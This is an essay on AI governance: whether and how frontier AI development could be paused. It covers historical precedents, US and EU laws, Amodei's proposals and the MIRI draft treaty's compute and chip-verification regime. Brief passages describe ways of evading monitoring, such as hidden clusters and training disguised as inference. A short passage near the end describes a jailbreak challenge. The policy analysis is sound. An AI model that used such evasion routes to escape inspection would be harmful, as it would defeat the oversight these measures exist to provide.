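| Result | No known clone | About ten nuclear states | Pause lifted after three years | Rules within two years | Almost complete phase-out | Undecided |

Nuclear weapons are the main precedent for restraint on a technology with high military value. Between 31 and 38 countries started or considered a weapons program, and most of them gave up. Heninger counts about ten countries with the bomb today and thinks only the United States and France developed it independently. Testing bans may also have limited the power of the weapons. The largest nuclear explosion took place in 1961, although there was little military use for anything bigger.

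This is an impressive record for a treaty that aims to limit the spread of a weapon. It is less encouraging for people who want nobody to build superintelligence, because efforts to prevent the first bomb failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works on what AI policy can learn from this history. After the war, the American Baruch Plan would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it because, according to one of these works, it saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. The same work argues that the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. American and Chinese leaders don't yet share a view like that about AI.

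Gain-of-function research is the closest match to AI in the danger of a single mistake, since one leak could start a pandemic. The United States paused funding for it in 2014 and replaced the pause with case-by-case review three years later. This is discouraging, as sceptics of regulation have pointed out, but the pause was a weak test because it covered only federal money in one country.

The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA experiments was voluntary, and most scientists seem to have complied. It was never meant to be lasting. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a memoir by the biochemist Paul Berg, who recalled that the guidelines from the Asilomar conference became the basis of official American rules in July 1976. Berg knew of no harm to public health from the research in the 33 years after the conference. Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for pacing or licensing AI but a poor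 one for banning it.

Asilomar also took place before there was much of a biotechnology industry. Genentech, the field's first famous company, was founded in 1976. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* (2026) compares Asilomar with Amodei's call for pacing and concludes that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may be able to. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

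The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful of the four. Countries used it to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. They restricted trade with countries that stayed out and gave poorer countries extra time and money, and eventually every member of the United Nations joined. In the 2010s, scientists found from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

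Negotiators on AI could copy the CFC treaty's trade restrictions, since chipmaking is even more concentrated than CFC production was. But they could not reproduce the two conditions that gave the treaty room for error: manufacturers had substitutes to sell, and a few years of cheating in one region did only slight damage to the ozone layer.

### Choosing cases after the fact

Anyone can build a persuasive list of technologies that people stopped, or of technologies that nobody could stop. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected cases of restraint and written about how hard they are to interpret. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), he argues that people tend to underestimate how common restraint is. The weapons that arms control failed to stop are well known, but few people have heard of the 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed, or of the radiological "death dust"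 that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned. People who do learn of such a project may decide that it could never have worked, and that governments would have raced to build it if they had thought it could.

Sometimes that explanation is correct. Maas accepts that some projects ended because they looked impractical or too expensive, and others because of bureaucratic infighting. He finds only a few in which worries about risk, treaty obligations or public pressure were clearly decisive. Some of his examples are disputable. He suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century because buyers thought petrol engines more masculine, but poor batteries may have mattered more. When Maas described his list in a forum comment, it had about 160 candidates, and he said that many needed much more investigation.

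AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* is biased in the other direction. It collects cases in which someone expected to gain from a technology but held back because of harm to other people. The project can show that such cases exist and suggest what they have in common, but it can't show how often people resist a temptation, because it leaves out everyone who gave in. By late 2023, AI Impacts had investigated only three cases: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. None of them offered one company or country the kind of advantage that AI developers expect.

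Barnett and colleagues also choose their cases selectively. They cite Catholic monarchies that failed to control the printing press, British bans on exporting machinery, which smugglers defeated, and American limits on encryption that collapsed in the 1990s. Drago objects in *Technocalvinism* that their theory is impossible to disprove, because if people develop a technology, it must have offered a decisive advantage, and if they don't, it must not have been so useful. The criticism is fair, though believers in restraint can make the opposite mistake of assuming that every abandoned technology was valuable and that people chose to give it up.

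A better test would list the technologies that several rich organisations were already racing to build, and that they expected at the time to bring quick profits or military superiority, and then count how many they gave up. The list would include nuclear weapons, which a limited number of countries ended up owning, but not cloning, because no such race ever began.

Maas thinks restraint by a single developer or country was easier when a project took a long time and produced nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thinks these conditions are weaker or missing for AI. The first is clearly missing, because every step towards superintelligence so far has produced something customers will pay for.

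The cloning analogy therefore shows only that people can leave a feasible technology alone for years without a world government, a complete set of national laws or a treaty that everyone signs. This refutes the claim that whatever can be built will be built, but it doesn't make restraint likely for AI, which has richer backers, more military value and much less room for failure. Better evidence about the odds would have to come from AI itself, including how frightened governments become and how long dangerous systems continue to need large data centers. Despite his doubts about the analogy, Barnett put the chance of legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years at between 10 and 50 percent, partly because calls for regulation had grown quickly along with the abilities of AI.

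## What national regulation can do

Unlike most cloning laws, a law on frontier AI would have to restrain rich companies with a strong reason to break it. But most of these companies are American, and a national government can inspect them, fine them and take them to court.

### Permission one step at a time

Under a licensing regime, a company planning a large training run would first check whether it needed a license. That could depend on the amount of compute, the capability of the company's latest model, or how fast its models were improving. If it needed a license, the company would write a safety case and send it to a reviewing body that does not build AI. The reviewers would test the argument, ask for more evidence, and then allow the run, allow it with conditions, or refuse. A company that went ahead anyway would face penalties, which would have to outweigh what it could hope to gain.

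A model can do damage before anyone sells it, as OpenAI's agents did in July, so a thorough regime would require the company to get permission before training it, before its own staff use it, and before releasing it.

Before training, reviewers have no finished model to examine, so the company has to predict from smaller models what the new one will be able to do. It could argue that the model will be too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it won't try. The first claim is the easiest to test, but companies lose that argument as their models improve. Showing that a highly capable model won't try to cause a catastrophe requires solving the alignment problem.

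The effect of regulation depends heavily on whether the developer has to prove that a system is safe or the government has to prove that it is dangerous. A safety case puts the burden on the developer, so weak evidence means no permission. If the burden is on the government, the developer can go ahead when the evidence is weak. Anthropic's early tests of biological risk could not show whether its models were safe or dangerous, so the first rule would have stopped those models and the second would have allowed them.

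Carlsmith is more hopeful about national regulation than about international restraint. National governments can already set and enforce rules, while no international body has the same power over countries. One of a state's main purposes is also to solve coordination problems that private companies won't solve themselves. He thinks close allies could plausibly adopt similar rules.

Even so, Carlsmith calls himself "still fairly pessimistic in a more absolute sense". Regulation can go wrong in many ways, and a clumsy attempt could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. Competition from abroad also weakens the case for restraint at home, since another country may be less careful. His hope depends partly on political will, which he thinks could change dramatically once AI starts transforming the world.

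### What exactly the law would forbid

The bill from Sanders and Casar would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities. Suppose it becomes law, and a company starts a training run in January, expecting the model to stay below that threshold. In May, its testers find that the model beats the best experts in nearly every field they try. The company has broken the law, though nobody could have known in January that it would, and the banned system now exists and can be stolen.

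There would also be no obvious day on which the model crossed the line. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that AI is surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". Until it has done so in every domain, a company's lawyers can point to something the model still does badly. According to Common Dreams, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. That could prevent the January run, but whoever wrote the rules would still have to define what they covered.

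The Trump administration has made the term "superintelligence" less useful. An executive order of 29 September directs the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where legally possible, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. If officials use the term for every chatbot, a law banning superintelligence will need a different term for the systems it covers.

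A compute threshold gives earlier warning, because a company knows roughly how many calculations a training run will take before it starts. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and the European Union at 10²⁵. But as training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less compute and stay below any fixed threshold. If the compute needed halved each year (an invented rate), a model that takes 8 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ in three years, and soon afterwards a developer could build it without reaching the 10²⁶ threshold. Some improvements need very little compute. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024, and within about four months university researchers were adding similar abilities to existing models for less than $5,000.

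Thresholds can also become too low. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, puts today's frontier training runs at about 10²⁷ operations, so the European threshold now covers models trained with as little as one percent of that compute. A legislature could let a regulator change the threshold every year, though companies would then lobby the regulator about where to set it.

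Capability tests come closer to measuring what people fear, but they have the weaknesses that made Anthropic's own thresholds so ambiguous. Speed of progress may be easier to measure. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the nonprofit METR used Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff to estimate that the company's pace had doubled in a year. Anthropic had invited METR in, but a legal trigger based on speed would work only if companies had to open their records.

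A workable law would probably use compute to decide which projects reviewers look at and capability tests to decide what happens next. It would probably also let the regulator add to the law's list of methods, because a fixed list invites evasion. The 1994 American ban on assault weapons, for example, named particular rifles and features, and manufacturers kept selling similar rifles without those features.

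### The laws that exist

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

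Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes all three laws as transparency legislation. Anthropic supported them as a way to collect evidence about risks, which could then be used to write more precise laws. A company that discovers a frightening risk and reports it on time has therefore done most of what these laws require, and can continue training.

The EU AI Act goes further. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale or have them withdrawn from the market, and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer must also notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the compute threshold, which may be before training ends. But it doesn't have to ask permission, and the Act exempts research and development done before a model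 reaches the market. If a company trained a dangerous model in the United States and used it only internally, the Commission could do little about it.

| Law or proposal | Trigger | Power to block release | Power to stop training |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ operations | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | No | No |
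| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Yes | No |
| Amodei's June 2026 proposal | 10²⁵ operations, plus high revenue or research spending | Yes | No |
| Amodei's November 2026 proposal | Mainly capability thresholds | Yes | Yes |
| Moratorium | Any training of the forbidden kind | Yes | Yes |

None of the existing laws lets a government stop a training run. A moratorium would need that power, as well as inspectors with access to data centers and much heavier penalties. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is trivial for a frontier AI company. A fine of three percent of turnover is more serious, since it would be $1.5 billion for a company with annual sales of $50 billion. A single American state would also struggle to enforce a halt, however severe its penalties, because companies could train elsewhere.

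Governments can sometimes interrupt the use of a model without a special law. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the US government forced Anthropic in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, although Congress had not passed a federal AI law. A moratorium built on improvised powers like this would be risky, since companies could challenge them in court and the next president could decline to use them.

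### Federal policy in the United States

Federal policy consists mostly of executive orders and voluntary promises. The main dispute has been over preemption, which means overriding state laws with federal ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and cut off some broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

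The administration has opposed even modest rules from its own party. A Republican legislator in Utah proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader.

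On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Companies are to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of fixing problems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The precautions are sensible, but the accord sets no common testing method, and no official can refuse permission for anything.

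The most important bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. The original text would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan published a summary of a new version that would preserve stricter state laws. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the head of a technology trade group still wants one standard for all fifty states, arguing that conflicting rules are costly, especially for small firms. A Utah legislator replied that a three-year override would be "a lifetime in AI", but he thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

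The midterm elections in November gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice, though it isn't yet clear what the new majority will do. Trump has rejected a slowdown and could veto one, and Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. A federal moratorium before 2029 therefore looks unlikely unless Trump changes his mind, whether on his own or because of an accident.

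### Amodei's proposals from June to November

In his June essay, Amodei argues that regulators should treat frontier models like airplanes, which have to pass technical tests. Government testers or licensed private organizations would examine models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only to address those four risks, and the law would have to guard against political favoritism. Amodei adds that AI may soon resemble nuclear material more than airplanes, which could call for harsher measures.

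He is wary of rigid rules. From Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy, he thinks a fixed list of requirements can make a company spend 95 percent of its compliance work on things that turn out to matter very little, while missing some of the biggest risks. This is a good argument for safety cases, which a developer can fit to the system it is building. Safety cases also give reviewers more to judge, so the regime depends heavily on how good the reviewers are.

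The bill that Anthropic's lobbyists took to Congress in October was much weaker than the June essay suggested. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Only the Commerce Department could act, it would need an order from a federal judge, and the bill would override some state rules, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. California's law uses similar figures to define the risks that a company must plan for and report, rather than as a threshold for government action.

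Part 2 of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 30 November, is the first of Amodei's proposals that would let a government stop development as well as release. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block either step if the risk was unacceptable. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company. An agency would also set capability thresholds and stop companies from training or deploying models beyond them unless safety and security had improved to match. According to Hot Air's summary, these limits would apply even to models that pose no imminent danger. Amodei prefers them to a cap on compute.

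Amodei's most novel idea is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, under which a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The agency could lengthen the wait, and there would probably be exceptions for safety work. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, much shorter than the one he wants for everybody (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

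The wait would matter more as development got faster. Suppose each new model helps to build the next one. If building a model takes 120 days, a 90-day wait stretches each cycle to 210 days, which reduces the pace from three cycles a year to 1.7. If AI has cut the building time to 10 days, the wait reduces the pace from more than 36 cycles a year to fewer than four. Even four large jumps a year could be too many for anyone to check properly. A company might also train a series of slightly better models and maintain that none was "significantly more capable" than the one before.

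Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI thinks the waiting periods are too short and that nothing in the plan would prevent AI progress from accelerating dramatically. That seems right about the waiting periods alone, but the capability thresholds could do much more if the agency set them strictly and had tests it could trust. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the proposals but doubts they would constrain companies in practice. He can't see how to specify a risk report that a company like xAI or Meta couldn't easily game, and he points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it actually uses.

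### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the officials or rules meant to restrain it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei worries at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the regulator who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he expects large companies, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and shut everyone else out. Hot Air adds that the outside auditors come largely from a safety movement with close ties to Anthropic.

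Most of the proposed rules would exempt start-ups. Anthropic's June framework covers only developers that train models above 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A small company might benefit from such a law, since it would restrain only its larger competitors. The exemption would help less as the company grew, because the company would then have to satisfy a regulator that had learned how to regulate AI from the incumbents.

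A more likely form of capture is that the companies end up with weak rules and official approval. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warn that companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", because regulators don't know how to tell in advance which models will be dangerous. Airplane regulation is a worrying model because the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 Max, and two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. Under Anthropic's October draft, AI companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

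Anthropic's lobbying gives critics some support. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that the company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the October bill "pretty reasonable" at the time, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. By the end of November he was much harsher. He praised Amodei's new essay but noted that the October draft was the only federal bill the company had backed, and that the draft attempted none of what the essay describes. He predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws, though he says he would love to be wrong.

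Part 2 answers several of these complaints. Amodei now wants states to remain largely free to pass stricter laws, and he doesn't want compliance with a federal law to protect a company from lawsuits over harm it has caused. A captured law would normally protect companies from both. The proposals would also slow Anthropic down while it is near the front. I would put more weight on Bullock's test, which is to write the bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic publicly supports it.

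The danger of regulatory capture is also a reason to prefer simple rules. A regulator who judges safety cases has a lot of discretion, and companies can influence how it is used through expertise, friendship or the offer of a later job. A halt on training above a fixed amount of compute leaves the regulator much less discretion, though companies could still influence decisions about exceptions and when to lift the halt.

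### The lead over China

An American law would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them. Hot Air argues that the gap is smaller, citing an index on which a Chinese model released in November scored within a point of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If the lead is nine months, and a new law delays each generation of American models by 90 days without delaying Chinese ones, the lead would be gone after three generations.

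That calculation assumes that the United States does nothing else. The Indian Express reports that, besides tighter chip controls, Amodei wants to prevent model theft and stop rivals from training on the outputs of American models without permission. If Chinese developers depend on copying, they will also slow down when there is less to copy. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, especially because catching up is easier than pushing the frontier forward.

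Some regulation would help protect the lead. Amodei's June proposal, for example, would make companies secure their models against theft and regularly test their defenses. A power to block releases could also cover Chinese companies that want to sell their models in the United States, though it would be hard to stop people from downloading a model that is free to copy.

These replies are strongest for rules that delay developers by weeks or a few months. American companies could probably stay ahead under a careful licensing system, at least while chip controls hold. A national moratorium would be much harder to defend. If American developers stopped and Chinese developers kept going, a lead of six to twelve months would be gone after a halt of about that length, and China would then have the most capable AI in the world.

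## What an international moratorium would have to contain

A halt that lasts longer than the American lead has to include China, and even that may not be enough. Researchers at MIRI estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, developers elsewhere would catch up in a couple of years. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI wrote the most detailed draft treaty so far, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want a halt that could last for decades, and they don't expect governments to sign such a treaty soon.

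### The MIRI draft

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other countries. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, and both would have to agree to any new decision. A technical body would track chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits, and either country could veto its actions. In an emergency the body's director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

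Taiwan needs its own arrangement, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it. MIRI suggests modeling this on Taiwan's nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities.

The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Like existing AI laws, it sets its limits in terms of compute.

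| Training run, in operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, if it modifies an existing model | Banned |

These limits are severe. The ban starts at a tenth of the European Union's compute threshold and about a thousandth of the compute a frontier training run is thought to use today. People could keep using existing models, however much compute went into them, but could not improve them much. For a run in the middle band, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and training data and use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

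To enforce the limits, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were released in 2022, and move it to a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A hidden cluster of that size, running constantly, could break the reporting rule in about a week by performing 10²² operations, but would need about two years to perform the 10²⁴ that would break the ban.

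Companies could keep their large data centers if inspectors could monitor them. The inspectors might install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Military and intelligence sites could have less intrusive checks, which would make the treaty easier to sign but also give a government an obvious place to cheat.

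Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data center, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap yearly chip production. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) notes that if the stock of chips keeps growing during a halt, a secret project needs less time to reach the frozen frontier.

The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research on better AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or robotics, stays legal.

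Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the treaty. Members could buy chips under supervision, so a government that wanted a modern AI industry would have a reason to join. Against a violator, the coalition would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could go on to disrupt the project directly. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the treaty, Scher adds destroying infrastructure to the possible responses. If a single superintelligence could kill everyone, the coalition needs some last resort like this, but it could turn a dispute over a data center into a war between nuclear powers.

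### What would defeat the draft

Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would work technically if governments adopted it now, but they list several ways it could fail. The first is the discovery of a way to build AI with far less compute. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress in one step. Another jump like that could make the treaty's limits too loose before anyone noticed.

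Secret state projects, inside or outside the coalition, are another danger. Leaders who suspected one might have to choose between accepting that risk and ending the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

The draft also leaves the chips and factories in place so that people can go on using today's AI. This allows the quick restart that Krueger warned about. MIRI's researchers estimate that if the parties dismantled both, a violator might need a decade or more to restart.

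The last weakness has become more serious since the draft was written. The draft mainly restricts training and puts far fewer limits on inference (running a finished model). The paper warned that this would work only if the halt began before anyone trained a model that could automate much of AI research, and in August 2025 it judged that existing models were not obviously capable of this. AI now does much of the research coding at Anthropic, so a treaty signed today would probably have to police inference as well, which the paper expects to be more invasive and perhaps impossible to do reliably.

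Inference also weakens limits on training compute. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that would normally take 10²⁶ operations of training might take only 10²⁴ if the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts at each answer. A model trained just inside MIRI's limit could then match one trained with a hundred times as much compute. None of the existing compute thresholds that *Beyond Training* reviews imposes any obligations on inference.

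### Why chips are the point of control

Chips are hard to copy, unlike algorithms and finished models. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, describes how few companies can make them. ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. A factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today. As a last resort, governments could halt production of new AI chips.

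Chips that companies have already sold are considerably harder to track than new production, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. A treaty could therefore be limited to new chips, which will soon outnumber the old ones. MIRI rejects this, arguing that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

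Large data centers are hard to hide because they need so much power. An H100 can draw about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 50,000 American homes. Sixteen need about 11 kilowatts, within the range of a home charger for an electric car. MIRI's researchers think intelligence agencies could probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to be difficult below 100. Their proposed limit is 16 H100s, so they rely on sales records, domestic police and informers to find small clusters.

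Anthropic is more doubtful, warning in June that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that their inputs are general-purpose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). A satellite can find a large data center about as easily as a silo, so the warning about concealment applies more to what a data center is doing than to where it is.

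*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that the United States could introduce in about a year to enforce its export controls. These would check whether chips are still where they should be, whether their users are legitimate, and whether they are being used for permitted work. Avellar and Grunewald think the same methods could help monitor an international agreement.

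A moratorium becomes harder to enforce as dangerous training runs get smaller. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of *How to Catch a GPU* by the same authors, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which governments can no longer enforce it.

### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed building the halt into the chips. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan in the Nautilus interview *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. They and the economist Barry Eichengreen summarised it in an article for Mint.

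Under a "hardwired pause", factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These would restrict some operations that training requires but inference doesn't. One kind has an approved model's weights, the numbers that training produces, built into its circuits. Chips with built-in weights already exist, but they are unattractive to buy while companies keep replacing their models. A long pause would remove that drawback.

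The pause would begin with a halt in the production of training chips and a census of existing ones. Inspectors would monitor the existing chips until enough inference-only chips were available to replace them, and the training chips would then be retired. The pause is intended to last about ten years. During that time, people could still use approved models, and some training chips could remain in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared research.

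The main advantage over the MIRI draft is that, once the old chips were gone, a country that abandoned the agreement would have no large stock of training chips to switch back on and would first have to make more. But the factories would remain, and a government that controlled one could return to the old designs.

The riskiest period would be the first few years, when most chips could still be used for training. An operator might secretly train a model while claiming to serve customers, so inspectors would need a way to detect this. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes three methods and argues that at least one would have to work very well. Operators could prove that declared work accounts for more than 95 percent of the computation. They could wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, which would destroy the progress of a secret training run. Or inspectors could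 recompute the outputs to check that they carried almost no hidden data off the chips. To the author's knowledge, nobody had built a prototype that met any of these standards.

Fithian agrees that the tools need time, but argues that they don't have to catch small violations. OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. It is hard to secretly divert that many chips for that long. He adds that businesses report expensive computers to the tax authorities to claim deductions, so most chips have left a paper trail. By his account, all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

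This is persuasive for the first few years, but less so for a decade. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, training a model like Astra would take about 400 of today's chips after five years and fewer than two after ten. The article in Mint concedes that the length of the pause depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. A long pause would probably slow these gains, as Heninger expects, but I still think it is optimistic to rely on chip controls alone for ten years. A pause of that length probably also needs limits on research, like those in the MIRI draft.

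The pause would also leave companies with approved models without new rivals for years, so the plan calls for regulators to stop them from exploiting their position. It also predicts that the United States and China will join only if each can verify that the other is pausing. Holliday thinks the hardest part may be political will.

### Why research is harder to check

Frontier training takes an enormous data center, but many of the ideas behind it come from small experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100s. MIRI's treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

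The other half took more compute. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a secret group that wanted to overtake the frontier would have to test its ideas at a larger scale. It would also need people with rare skills. Scher guesses that at most tens of thousands of people are worth watching, few enough that governments could interview many of them and notice where they work.

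Scher describes 28 possible methods, some of which need years of development. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to find secret projects. He suggests modeling rewards for informers on an American program for reporting financial crime, which pays 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to an informer's family.

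Known AI companies are easier to check because they have to cooperate. Auditors could work inside them full-time, as government inspectors do in American nuclear power plants. An AI could read a company's code and report only signs of banned research, so that human inspectors never saw the rest. Inspectors could also examine every training program on a monitored cluster for undeclared methods. This would stop anyone who ran a secret experiment from using the large declared data centers to build on what they had learned, though it would not catch the experiment itself.

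A ban could do a lot of good even if inspectors missed some violations, because most researchers want a legal job and investors would leave the field. Scher guesses informally that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, ten years under the ban would bring as much progress as five weeks to one year did before it. The hardwired pause would then look much safer than if efficiency kept improving at its present pace.

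But the guess depends on research needing people. Human researchers can inform on their employer or refuse to break the law, whereas a government with a secret data center and a capable enough model could run thousands of copies of it that would do neither. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem for this reason, and he is uncertain how well countries could verify a ban. This difficulty is another reason to start a halt early, before AI systems can do most of the research.

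### When the treaty should end

Most arms treaties include terms for withdrawal but don't define success. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer, and finds none with specific criteria for ending the agreement once it has achieved its purpose. This omission matters more for an AI moratorium than for a ban on biological weapons, because most people who propose halting AI want development to resume eventually, while nobody expects to want biological weapons back.

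The condition for resuming development depends on what the treaty is for. If the aim is to prevent a misaligned superintelligence, governments should wait for strong evidence about alignment. If they mainly fear misuse, they should wait for safeguards that hold up against determined attackers. If they fear mass unemployment, they should wait for workable plans to deal with it. Governments that joined for different reasons might disagree about whether the treaty had succeeded, even if they agreed on the facts.

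MIRI's draft is mainly about alignment. It suggests waiting to build superintelligence until the field has been solving alignment problems for years and experts agree that the methods work on superintelligence. It also suggests requiring strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build it. These conditions fit the aim, but someone would have to decide when each had been met.

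A more precise condition for ending the moratorium is easier to check but easier to meet without being safe. Finke describes an AI system that outsiders tried to trick into producing harmful output. Paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours on it, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that used the first test as its exit condition would have lifted the moratorium too soon. Companies that wanted to resume would also work hard to pass whatever test the treaty named. If the condition were a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to prolong the halt could cause one.

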